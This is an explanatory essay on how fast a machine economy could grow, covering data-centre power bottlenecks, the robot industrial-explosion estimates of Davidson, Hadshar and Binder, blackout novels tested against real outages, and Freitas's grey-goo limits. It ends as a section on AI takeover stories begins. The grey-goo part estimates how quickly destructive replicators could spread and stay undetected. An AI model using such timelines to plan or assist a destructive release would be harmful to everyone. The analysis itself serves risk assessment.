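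The remaining projects need new lines and substations. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* says yearly grid investment must rise by about half by 2030, from around $400 billion. Much of that money would go on equipment that is already scarce, such as large transformers. In June, 东方财富网's *IEA预警电力需求急剧上升 未来数据中心供电模式和技术风向是啥* (2026) relayed reports that nearly half of the US data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation, partly because transformers, batteries and other power equipment were in short supply. That figure is second-hand and combines cancellations with delays, which may last only a few months.

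Some developers try to avoid the queue by generating electricity on site from natural gas. These plants need spare capacity because an AI data centre's demand can swing by over half its rated capacity within a second, and because a generator may fail. The IEA calculates that on-site plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects tracked in the United States had started clearing land or building.

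Buyers also face a long wait for gas turbines. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and advanced models are sold out years ahead. According to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*, only a few foundries can make the blades and heat-resistant alloys for the hottest parts. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas would get large numbers of data centres running sooner. Data centres that wait for a grid connection may also depend on new turbines. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the November outlook's projection that gas will provide around 60 percent of US data centres' electricity by 2030.

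Developers can also get more computing from the power they have. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could do ten times as many simple tasks after a year. But users are moving to agents and video generation, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. A power shortage therefore limits how many demanding jobs AI systems can do at once much more than it limits what a single system can do.

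The robots would need far less electricity. If a working humanoid uses 500 watts, 10 million running continuously would draw 5 GW, a tenth of the capacity planned for those 93 AI sites. The demand would be spread across thousands of places, mostly through connections that warehouses and factories already have.

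## How fast an economy run by machines could grow

Denain and Rivière's robot forecasts leave people in charge of the factories and exclude robots that help to build more robots. If AI and robots replaced all human labour, neither restriction would apply. A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to run it, whereas a machine economy could make its own workers along with its steel and motors. Its growth rate would then depend on how long the machines take to copy themselves and everything they use.

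### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as a rough research note, divides this change into three stages. In the first, *AI-directed human labour*, workers carry phones or sensors, and AI advises each of them in real time and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while former office workers would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold, but only once. This stage needs no new robots, so it could come early.

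*Fully autonomous robot factories* follow when robots can do every physical job. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole reproduces without any single robot having to copy itself. In the final stage, *nanotechnology*, microscopic machines would do the building.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robot factories would take to double for the first time, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. The first uses the output of existing factories. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment, so capital that made only more capital would take about two years to pay for itself. With continuous reinvestment it would double in 1.4 years, because the new machines would start producing before the two years were up. Labour costs lengthen this, but running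 day and night and better management by AI shorten it, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from the value of a robot's work. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price depends on robot makers using existing factories. Building new ones quickly costs far more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one year.

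Both results depend on large corrections based on judgment. An appendix to the note ends with an estimate of "a few years", so the two results agree on one year less closely than they appear to. Doubling in one year would still be a big change, since the world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

### Animals as a guide to faster growth

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Across the US economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robot costs fell at the same rate, the time output takes to double would halve after every three doublings. Starting at 12 months per doubling, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years, output would be 512 times as large and doubling every six or seven weeks.

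Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the limit on growth, and conclude that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industry. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their populations double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks.

The animals show that physics allows a complex, mobile body to be copied that fast. They are a weaker guide to how fast an industry could grow, because a rat eats food that other organisms made and needs no mines, smelters or chip factories. Algae are a better comparison in that respect because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals. The fastest double every couple of hours, but algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

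The economy may also run short of energy before growth gets that fast. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as people have built so far. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, enough to bring the doubling time down to hours. But robots are a small part of an industrial economy, and the rest of it is already large. Five percent of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts (TW), and the world already uses about 18 TW. The economy could therefore double only nine times unless production came to use much less energy per unit of output. On the learning curve above, nine doublings would bring the doubling time down to six weeks, like a rat's, rather than to days, like a fruit fly's.

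### The von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces these rough ratios with government records in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. *Input-output tables* record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Combining the tables with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out gives the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

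A hypothetical economy with two industries and free labour illustrates how an economy run by machines could grow. Machine makers sell machines to each other and to power companies, and power companies sell energy.

| For $100 of yearly output | Energy used per year | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|
| Machine makers | $20 | $80 |
| Power companies | none | $300 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $80 of machines in the factories. It also needs $20 of energy, which takes another $60 of machines in power stations. The whole stock is worth $140, so $14 of the yearly output replaces worn-out machines and $86 adds to the stock:

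growth rate = 86 ÷ 140 = 0.61 per year

The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about 13.5 months. If power stations needed twice as many machines for the same output, the stock would be $200 and the growth rate would fall to 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. The whole economy would then take nearly 21 months to double, even though the machine factories worked as well as before.

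With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment each industry needs in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which all industries can grow together. Solving for it also gives the size each industry needs to be relative to the others.

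### Binder's estimate and what lowers it

Binder applies this to about 400 US industries as they were in 2017. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace the workers, but that every industry otherwise keeps its methods. A robot is assumed to cost $30,000, and factories to run around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. The central result is a growth rate of 0.79 per year, which doubles the economy in about 10.5 months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

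If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall to 0.46 and a doubling would take 18 months. This effect, shown in Binder's own table, is hard to call insignificant, although growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) nevertheless writes that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

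The next table adds one complication at a time, all with factories running around the clock.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mines and fuel suppliers need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
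| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction lags slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In a simplified economy with a single industry, the rate with a lag satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × lag)

where r is the rate without one. With r at 0.79, a six-month lag lowers growth to 0.59, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.37. The lag is only about half of the construction time, since builders put in the last materials just before a factory opens. A factory that takes a year to build therefore counts as a six-month lag.

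Under the same equation, lags limit growth more as machines improve. If better machines raised r tenfold, to 7.9, growth with a six-month lag would rise only fourfold, to about 2.4.

Worse metal ore lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 in total. Copper and nickel mines may need two or three times as much equipment per tonne after a few doublings, but iron is plentiful and mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that enough remains to build another copy of today's factories and infrastructure, but not to expand them fivefold. If oil and gas producers needed five times their present equipment, growth would fall to 0.58.

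Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. At costs projected for 2030, switching to nuclear power would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lower it to 0.45. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not power an economy through the night. Even so, it is well below the table's 0.70, which includes an allowance for mining and fuel that is meant to cover a cleaner grid too. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore probably take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder also concludes.

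### Why today's economy would start slowly

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent in the United States today. The share of primary metals rises from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and that of construction from under 5 to almost 20 percent. Machinery's share is small today because most output goes to consumers, who have little use for machine tools.

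In the two-industry example, suppose the economy starts with yearly outputs of $100 of energy and $40 of machines, and households use $92 of the energy. The machines in place are worth $332. Replacing worn-out ones takes $33.20 of the $40, leaving $6.80 to add new machines, enough for the economy to grow 2 percent a year. That is about as slow as a real economy, even though the industries use the same methods as before.

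Suppose robots take over all the work, households keep using $92 of energy, and everything else goes into expansion. Energy output doubles after 6.8 years, again 1.8 years later, and a third time 1.4 years after that, as the economy approaches its fastest growth rate.

Binder's model of this transition covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows more slowly because it is already a big industry and needs a lot of equipment. Its output takes 2.4 years to double even with no construction lags and everything above today's consumption reinvested. With a half-year lag and half of all output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

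The economy could plausibly double in four to five years, but only with far more saving than today, when private investment is about 18 percent of US GDP. With savings of 30 percent and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people use most existing buildings and much of the stock is housing.

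The model also assumes that a single planner makes every decision and knows the best path in advance. Real investors would bid against each other for the same machine tools, build some of the wrong factories and wait in queues like the one for transformers. On the other hand, companies may have built many more robots, power stations and chip factories by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

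### Cheaper equipment and older methods

All these estimates keep production methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* changes those methods, and with them the baseline, by removing capital and services that exist only for people, such as offices, staff lunches and drivers' cabs. It also gives each industry its own construction lag. Even with these lags, the change in methods alone brings the growth rate to 0.88 if AI shortens the lags to the fastest times that builders have achieved and eliminates the wait for permits.

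Building things to last less long allows still faster growth. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's output is a tiny share of the economy for almost all of that time. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner is the better investment. Cheap robot labour also favours older methods that used more workers and less equipment. The US economy of 1947 had a von Neumann rate more than twice today's, and Binder lets some industries return to methods from 1947, 1963, 1972 or 1987.

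Combining such changes gives a central range of 1 to 2 per year for the growth rate, so the economy would double every four to eight months. Removing offices is easy to defend, but the savings from less durable equipment are much less certain, because Claude, an AI model, estimated without measurements how far each type of equipment could be simplified.

The fourth part also leaves out capital that serves only human workers, and it estimates a growth rate of 1.15 for today's technology. This estimate does not replace the first part's 0.79 or the third part's 0.88, because it assumes leaner factories than the first part and apparently leaves out the lags included in the third.

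### Energy payback time as a speed limit

The fourth part asks how fast growth could become with better technology, beginning with energy. *Energy payback time* is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day pays back in ten days. Even if everything else were free, panels could not supply the energy for their own replacements any faster, which sets a ceiling:

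growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

In Binder's tables, today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years. That limits growth to 0.64 per year, so the economy could double no faster than about every 13 months. Including the rest of an economy running on such panels lowers the growth rate to 0.48 per year.

Today's solar panels are heavy because manufacturers build them to last about 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel has to last only long enough to help build the next ones. Binder therefore worked with Claude to design the lightest solar system that would work for a year. It includes batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, and it generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. The design depends on several things that do not exist yet, at least at the necessary scale.

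| What the design assumes | Where things stand |
|---|---|
| Panels are plastic film, about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out on sunny ground and staple down | Commercial panels are rigid and far heavier |
| Cells with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, turn about 25 percent of sunlight into power | Laboratory cells have reached 28 percent, but nobody makes them on a large scale |
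| Batteries that release energy by rusting iron, and store it by turning the rust back into iron, work daily for a year | One key catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours |
| Robots do all the work, and parts arrive just when they are needed | Supply chains cross oceans and need large stocks |
| Factories are close together and built to last about a year | Most factories last for decades |
| Mines can supply every material | Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 TW, over five times current world energy use |

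A ten-day payback would by itself allow a doubling every week. But the factories that make the panels also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, needs 16 days to process as much energy as went into its own construction. A slow-growing economy can ignore this because the cell runs for years. In a fast-growing one, most factories are nearly new and have had little time to earn back their energy. For this design, the growth rate g per day satisfies

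10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the energy for the solar power system and the second is the energy for the factories. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process the materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. The shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the system, with delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain.

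Supplying the 18 TW the world now uses would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of such panels, roughly the area of Sweden, not counting losses in batteries and power lines. Once growth stopped, people or robots would have to replace all the panels every year or switch to something more durable.

These doubling times of ten days to a month are a limit for the energy system alone, and the whole economy could grow much more slowly. In the fourth part's tables, making energy free would raise the growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with the faster energy system. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to calculate from physics.

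### Chips and practical know-how

Advanced chips may be the hardest part to copy. Their factories take about three years to build and depend on machines that only one company makes. When a reader raised this, Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that chip plants make up a small share of the capital and that investors can compensate for long lead times by building more plants. The lag equation supports this for an economy that is already growing steadily. A three-year build time means an average lag of a year and a half. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would have to commit about 2.4 times as much to chip plants as it would without the lag, which it could afford because the industry is small.

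Fast growth is harder in the first few years. A chip plant that opens in year four can't supply chips before then, however much is spent in year one, and the broad industry categories in the tables can hide a shortage of one essential machine. Binder concedes that he has not studied this in detail and that growth could be much slower if AI needs a thousand times more computing than he assumes. But robots' bodies could use older chips, and more efficient software could stretch the supply of advanced ones. A chip shortage therefore seems more likely to delay the first doublings than to prevent later ones.

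Practical know-how is a less visible obstacle. Input-output tables show that a factory bought steel and electricity, but not how its staff learned to stop a furnace lining from cracking. One reply is that AI able to do all human work could, by definition, learn such skills, and that one robot's experience could then be copied to millions. Binder also points out that remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so skilled control can already make up for clumsy hardware.

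This answers the objection better for established factories than for new ones. A chip plant improves by making wafers and measuring their faults, and each wafer takes about three months. Older methods pose a similar problem, since few people alive have run a factory with the methods of 1947.

Better management may also yield less than Davidson and Hadshar expect. They expect a threefold gain from AI making average firms as productive as the best. According to figures in Binder's third part, a US plant at the bottom of the top tenth produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the differences between plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as good management and skilled staff. The rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. The two comparisons use different measures of productivity, but the tenfold gain from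 AI-directed labour still looks optimistic.

### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid a machine economy or slow it with permits. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but doubts that it could stop growth everywhere, because the factories could be built almost anywhere and would enrich the places that hosted them. If two countries with equal output could both grow at a rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. In a simple version of Binder's model, investors who put just 0.1 percent of GDP a year into a self-reproducing industry could double total output in about 12 years.

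This argument is strongest once many countries can build the whole supply chain. At the start, the few countries that control advanced chips and the tools to make them could hold everyone else back if they agreed to. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, accepts that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, because the input-output tables measure what factories could do, while the argument that some country would always say yes rests on a judgment about politics.

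Another objection is that people would run out of things to want, leaving factories no reason to expand. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, and after a slow start, a machine economy could achieve that within a decade.

Later growth would need buyers other than consumers. Countries might expand their industries to out-produce each other in weapons, and companies might expand to avoid falling behind competitors. Some owners might want enormous projects for their own sake. Growth could therefore stop long before it reached any physical limit if the world were peaceful and had few rivalries, though an arms race could keep factories expanding even without consumers.

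### Why most economists forecast slow growth

Few economists expect anything like this soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2 percent. The respondents expected large advances in AI by 2030 but little change in how many people work, apart from the effects of ageing.

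Binder replies that such forecasts implicitly assume that full automation will not happen. He may be right, since economists who assume full automation also find very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

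The measures also differ. The survey asked about GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If machines made goods a hundred times cheaper, physical output could grow far more than GDP.

A deeper disagreement concerns tasks that resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that these "weak links" slow the growth explosion, because output depends on the tasks that improve slowly. Growth still explodes eventually in their baseline, but AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary.

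Binder counters that people freed from automated work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before workers ran short. By then, AI might have learned the last tasks too. This argument holds if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs where the factories need them. An accountant can learn to load a machine fairly quickly but can't easily become a specialist who repairs chip-making equipment. If only such specialists could do the last tasks, growth might slow well before production had increased 20-fold.

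Much of the remaining gap comes from how fast each side expects automation to proceed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 2 percent of the tasks still done by people have been automated each year. They obtained this figure with an AI research tool and plan to improve it. At that pace, people would still do half of today's human tasks in 34 years, whereas Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do all the work needed for production.

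## Stories of collapse within days

Even the fastest-growing economy in Binder's estimates takes months to double with anything like today's machines. In some popular stories, the world collapses much faster. In blackout novels, a continent loses its electricity in one evening and its social order within days. Blackouts do happen, but the novels make them last much longer. In stories about *grey goo*, tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves until nothing else is left. Nobody has built such a machine, so the timetable in these stories can only be checked against physics.

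### Two weeks without power in Europe

Marc Elsberg's *Blackout* (2012) is a thriller in which hackers attack the European power grid. In 2007, Elsberg began researching what a massive power failure would do, according to Publishers Weekly's *Spotlight on Marc Elsberg* (2017). Publishers Weekly's review, *Blackout*, describes riots, reactor leaks and coups in the days after the attack. Hausknecht (2023), in *Marc Elsberg, Blackout*, writes that the outage lasts more than two weeks.

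| In the story | Fit with real events |
|---|---|
| Friday evening in February: northern Italy goes dark, then much of Europe within about 20 minutes | Good. Spain and Portugal collapsed faster, though no recorded blackout has crossed so many borders |
| Same evening: petrol pumps, card payments and taps stop working, and airports cancel flights | Good |
| That night: a German official expects most regions to have power by morning | Good. Spain's transmission grid took about 15 hours |
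| Within days: food riots | Possible in some cities |
| Within days: nuclear plants leak radiation | Requires backup generators to fail as well |
| Within days: some governments fall to military coups | No precedent after so short an outage |
| More than two weeks: large parts of Europe lack power | Beyond anything recorded over so large an area |

Power grids usually restart within a day or so when the equipment still works. To keep a continent dark for two weeks, hackers would have to ruin equipment at very many sites or defeat one restart after another. Known attacks have done much less. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored the power within about six hours, partly by working switches by hand. Russian missiles have destroyed much of Ukraine's generating capacity since 2022, but this has usually led to rationing rather than weeks of nationwide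 blackout.

*Folgen und Ablauf eines Blackouts* (2024), a chapter in a German book, notes that Europe's major outages have all been either brief or confined to a small area. It concludes that nobody can realistically estimate the effects of a larger one and that planners should assume the probable worst case. Wolfram Geier and Peter Lauwe, writing in the German political journal APuZ (2024), consider a long, widespread outage unlikely, despite growing risks from natural disasters, cyberattacks and war.

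The novel's French nuclear plant has three separate backup systems for each reactor and enough diesel for seven days. A two-week outage would outlast that fuel, but Europe has fewer than a hundred nuclear power sites, and one delivery of diesel to each would cover the second week. A leak within days would therefore require the generators themselves to fail, as they did at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 after a tsunami flooded them.

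Power cuts can help bring down a government. In October 2025, the army took power in Madagascar less than three weeks after protests began over water and electricity cuts, but people there had put up with such cuts for years. According to Power Magazine, the hackers in Elsberg's novel go on to attack the United States and Japan, and the world survives with enormous losses.

### A year after an electromagnetic pulse

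In William Forstchen's *One Second After* (2009), the initial damage is far greater. A nuclear explosion high above the United States sends out an electromagnetic pulse that disables every modern electrical device and most cars. In Black Mountain, North Carolina, food and antibiotics run out, and a twelve-year-old girl with diabetes dies for lack of insulin. Residents take two months to reach the next town by telephone, using an antique set. The army arrives after a year, when only 30 million of 300 million Americans are still alive.

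The medical details are the most realistic part. In the German parliament's blackout study, insulin also runs short and nursing homes fail early. Slow grid repair is also plausible if the pulse ruined many large transformers, because replacements take years.

The idea that an electromagnetic pulse would permanently stop nearly every vehicle is more doubtful. A US government commission exposed 37 cars, built between 1986 and 2002, to simulated pulses. Three stopped while running, and their drivers could have restarted them. The tests don't support the idea, but they don't rule out worse damage, because the commission stopped increasing the pulse strength once a car malfunctioned, and newer cars contain more electronics.

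The death toll in these stories exceeds historical precedent more than any of their other claims. A country losing 90 percent of its people in a year at a steady rate would lose half of its remaining population every 3.6 months. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight over several years.

American farms and silos usually hold around 100 million tonnes of maize in late spring, most of it meant for animals and fuel. At 600 grams per person a day, or about 2,200 calories, this would feed 300 million people for a year and a half. The diet would be poor, but most people could live on it for some time. Delivering it would take 7,200 lorry loads a day, at 25 tonnes each. If each round trip took four days, this would require about 29,000 lorries, roughly 1 percent of those in the country's heaviest class.

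The novel's death toll therefore requires nearly all lorries and trains to stay out of action for months, with no help from abroad. Yet by the end China has 500,000 soldiers on the American west coast, so ships could evidently cross the Pacific.

### Grey goo in two hours

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the best-known warning about grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas asked how long this ecophagy, or eating of the environment, would really take.

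Freitas starts with a single machine of about 70 million atoms that weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copies itself in 100 seconds. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, and 23 percent of that is carbon, the main building material in his designs. The machines could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms:

time = copying time × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass) = 100 seconds × 76 = 7,600 seconds

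This is just over two hours. The formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, so the total mass grows 2.7-fold every 100 seconds. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, the mass only doubles in that time, and the 109 doublings needed take three hours.

This calculation proves little by itself. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, so by the same arithmetic they could consume the biosphere in little more than a day. They don't, because each kind can digest only certain foods and needs the right temperature and acidity. Freitas thinks a machine able to eat everything would be very hard to build and highly unlikely to arise by accident.

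The 100 seconds are uncertain as well. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 living species and nine artificial systems, real or proposed, and found that copying time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. Their trend line gives about 11 minutes for Freitas's machine, which would lengthen the two hours to more than 13. One molecular machine of their own design would take about a thousand times as long to copy itself as the trend line suggests, but they thought later designs could copy themselves 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size. For machines a metre across or larger, they expected months or years per copy, broadly in line with the estimates for robot factories.

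### Travel, scarce elements and energy

The two-hour calculation also assumes that the machines always have raw material within reach. From a single starting point, they soon use up what is around them, and then only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. The edge can move no faster than the machines can travel. Without engines, they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second, and Freitas estimates that they would take about 30 days to cover the world. Releasing them at 10,000 sites spread evenly over the Earth would cut that to six hours.

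Scarce elements slow the copying. The machine designs that Freitas examined contain 4 to 8 percent sulphur, but living matter, judging by the human body, contains only about 0.2 percent. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times its own mass of food to collect enough. At worst, this lengthens the copying time from 100 seconds to 4,100, and the total time from two hours to three and a half days. All the sulphur in living things would also be enough for only a tenth to a quarter of the machines in the calculation, so the rest would have to come from soil and rock. A designer could avoid much of this problem by choosing other materials.

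Living matter would also be the main source of energy. On land it holds about 100 megajoules (MJ) per square metre, at least ten times as much as a day's sunlight provides. Ordinary rock contains too little usable energy for such machines to consume the Earth's crust as well. Even the biosphere might not contain enough energy to turn all its carbon into a diamond-like material, because building the material takes more energy than the living matter supplies.

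### Waste heat

Freitas considers heat the strictest limit. Following Drexler, he assumes that the machines release 100 MJ of waste heat per kilogram. For the whole 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, that makes 5 × 10²³ joules. If the conversion takes 20 months, or 5.3 × 10⁷ seconds, the extra heat over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres is

5 × 10²³ ÷ (5.3 × 10⁷ × 5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 19 watts per square metre

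A warmer surface radiates more heat into space. In Freitas's simple model of the Earth, this radiation increases by about 4.9 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. An extra 19 watts per square metre of heat would therefore warm the surface by 19 ÷ 4.9, or 3.9 °C, which agrees with his figure of about 4 °C. The model leaves out the oceans, which would delay the warming, and greenhouse gases, which would increase it.

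The estimate of total heat is probably too high, however. Drexler's 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machine, and only the carbon would end up in machines. Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release 10²³ joules. If the machines released about a fifth of the estimated heat, they could finish in four or five months instead of 20 and cause the same warming.

The next table uses Freitas's original total and shows how much the result depends on efficiency. Each entry is the shortest time in which the planet could shed the heat at a given temperature.

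| Waste heat per kilogram | 4 °C of warming | 19 °C of warming | Surface at the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 16 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 11 days | 38 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 23 minutes |

If the machines released 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they converted, they could not convert all living things within Drexler's "matter of days", because the heat would boil those living things first. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, heat would hardly matter, and the speed would depend on how fast the machines could copy themselves and travel.

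Under the heat limit, growth is exponential only at the start. A kilogram of machines that copies itself every 100 seconds gives off a million watts. If the Earth warmed by 19 °C, it could shed an extra 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is the heat from about 50 million tonnes of these machines, or only 0.001 percent of the mass of all living matter. After that, each time the number of machines doubles, each one must work at half its previous speed, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

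Faster conversion is easier to detect because it releases the same heat in less time. If the machines finished in two months instead of 20, they would give off 190 watts per square metre and warm the surface by more than 30 °C. Satellites could pick out hot areas long before that, and Freitas recommends watching the whole surface continuously in infrared. Machines that stayed cool enough to avoid detection this way would need many years, and surveys of soil and water could still find them. Very slow machines might never finish, because plants could grow back as fast as the machines consumed them.

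### Objections from Finney and McCluskey

In one of two replies that appeared within weeks, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the calculations but rejected the reassuring conclusion. The 20-month figure applies only if the machines spread slowly enough to keep their heat from being detected in the world's average temperature. Finney found this assumption absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York before they detected the warming.

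Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ. Plants use 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so Freitas was assuming machines less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ, Freitas's estimate of seven months for the hotter case falls to about three weeks. (The table gives four months and 11 days, respectively. Freitas's method gives longer times because it assigns all the heat to the last doubling, then adds the same amount of time for the earlier ones.) Freitas defends his figure by arguing that early designs would probably waste a lot of energy, especially if they had to digest every kind of living thing, and that no known design comes close to 0.1 MJ. His argument is reasonable for a first generation of machines, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

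Peter McCluskey's objection in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000) is probably the more damaging one. The machines don't have to convert everything they destroy. They could turn a tenth of the living matter into new machines and break up or store the rest, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat. Together with Finney's 10 MJ, this cuts the 20 months to six days. Drexler's timetable then looks possible again, except that machines from a single site would still need weeks to travel.

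Even a tenth may be more than they would need, because food crops make up only about 2 percent of the world's plant matter and people would starve without them. Freitas's heat limit therefore applies to converting the whole biosphere, which is a much larger task than killing most people.

Both critics also objected that Freitas treats detection as the hard part. McCluskey pointed to AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which people often notice early and still fail to contain. Freitas's own calculation for *grey dust*, airborne machines that multiply using sunlight and carbon dioxide, shows how little time a warning can give. Machines already spread around the world would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it 3.5 hours later. Instruments a million times more sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning, because the machines multiply a millionfold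 in that time.

Freitas proposes countering grey dust with a fleet of other tiny machines, launched from a million sites, that would sweep the air with fine nets. One sweep would take about 24 hours, longer than the 14 hours' warning from the better instruments. He argues that the defenders could still catch up, because the dust stops growing exponentially once it shades itself. This would work only if the defenders had already been designed, built and distributed.

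To monitor living things on the ground, Freitas describes 10²¹ machines that would inspect every plant and animal cell about once a year. Finney thought this system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone had built the system.

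## Stories of AI takeover and the industry they require

The AI systems in four recent takeover stories need factories, power stations and workers, at least at first, whereas a swarm of self-copying molecular machines would not. We can therefore compare the stories' timelines with how fast people build factories and power stations today.

### Forecast, nightmare, illustration and plan

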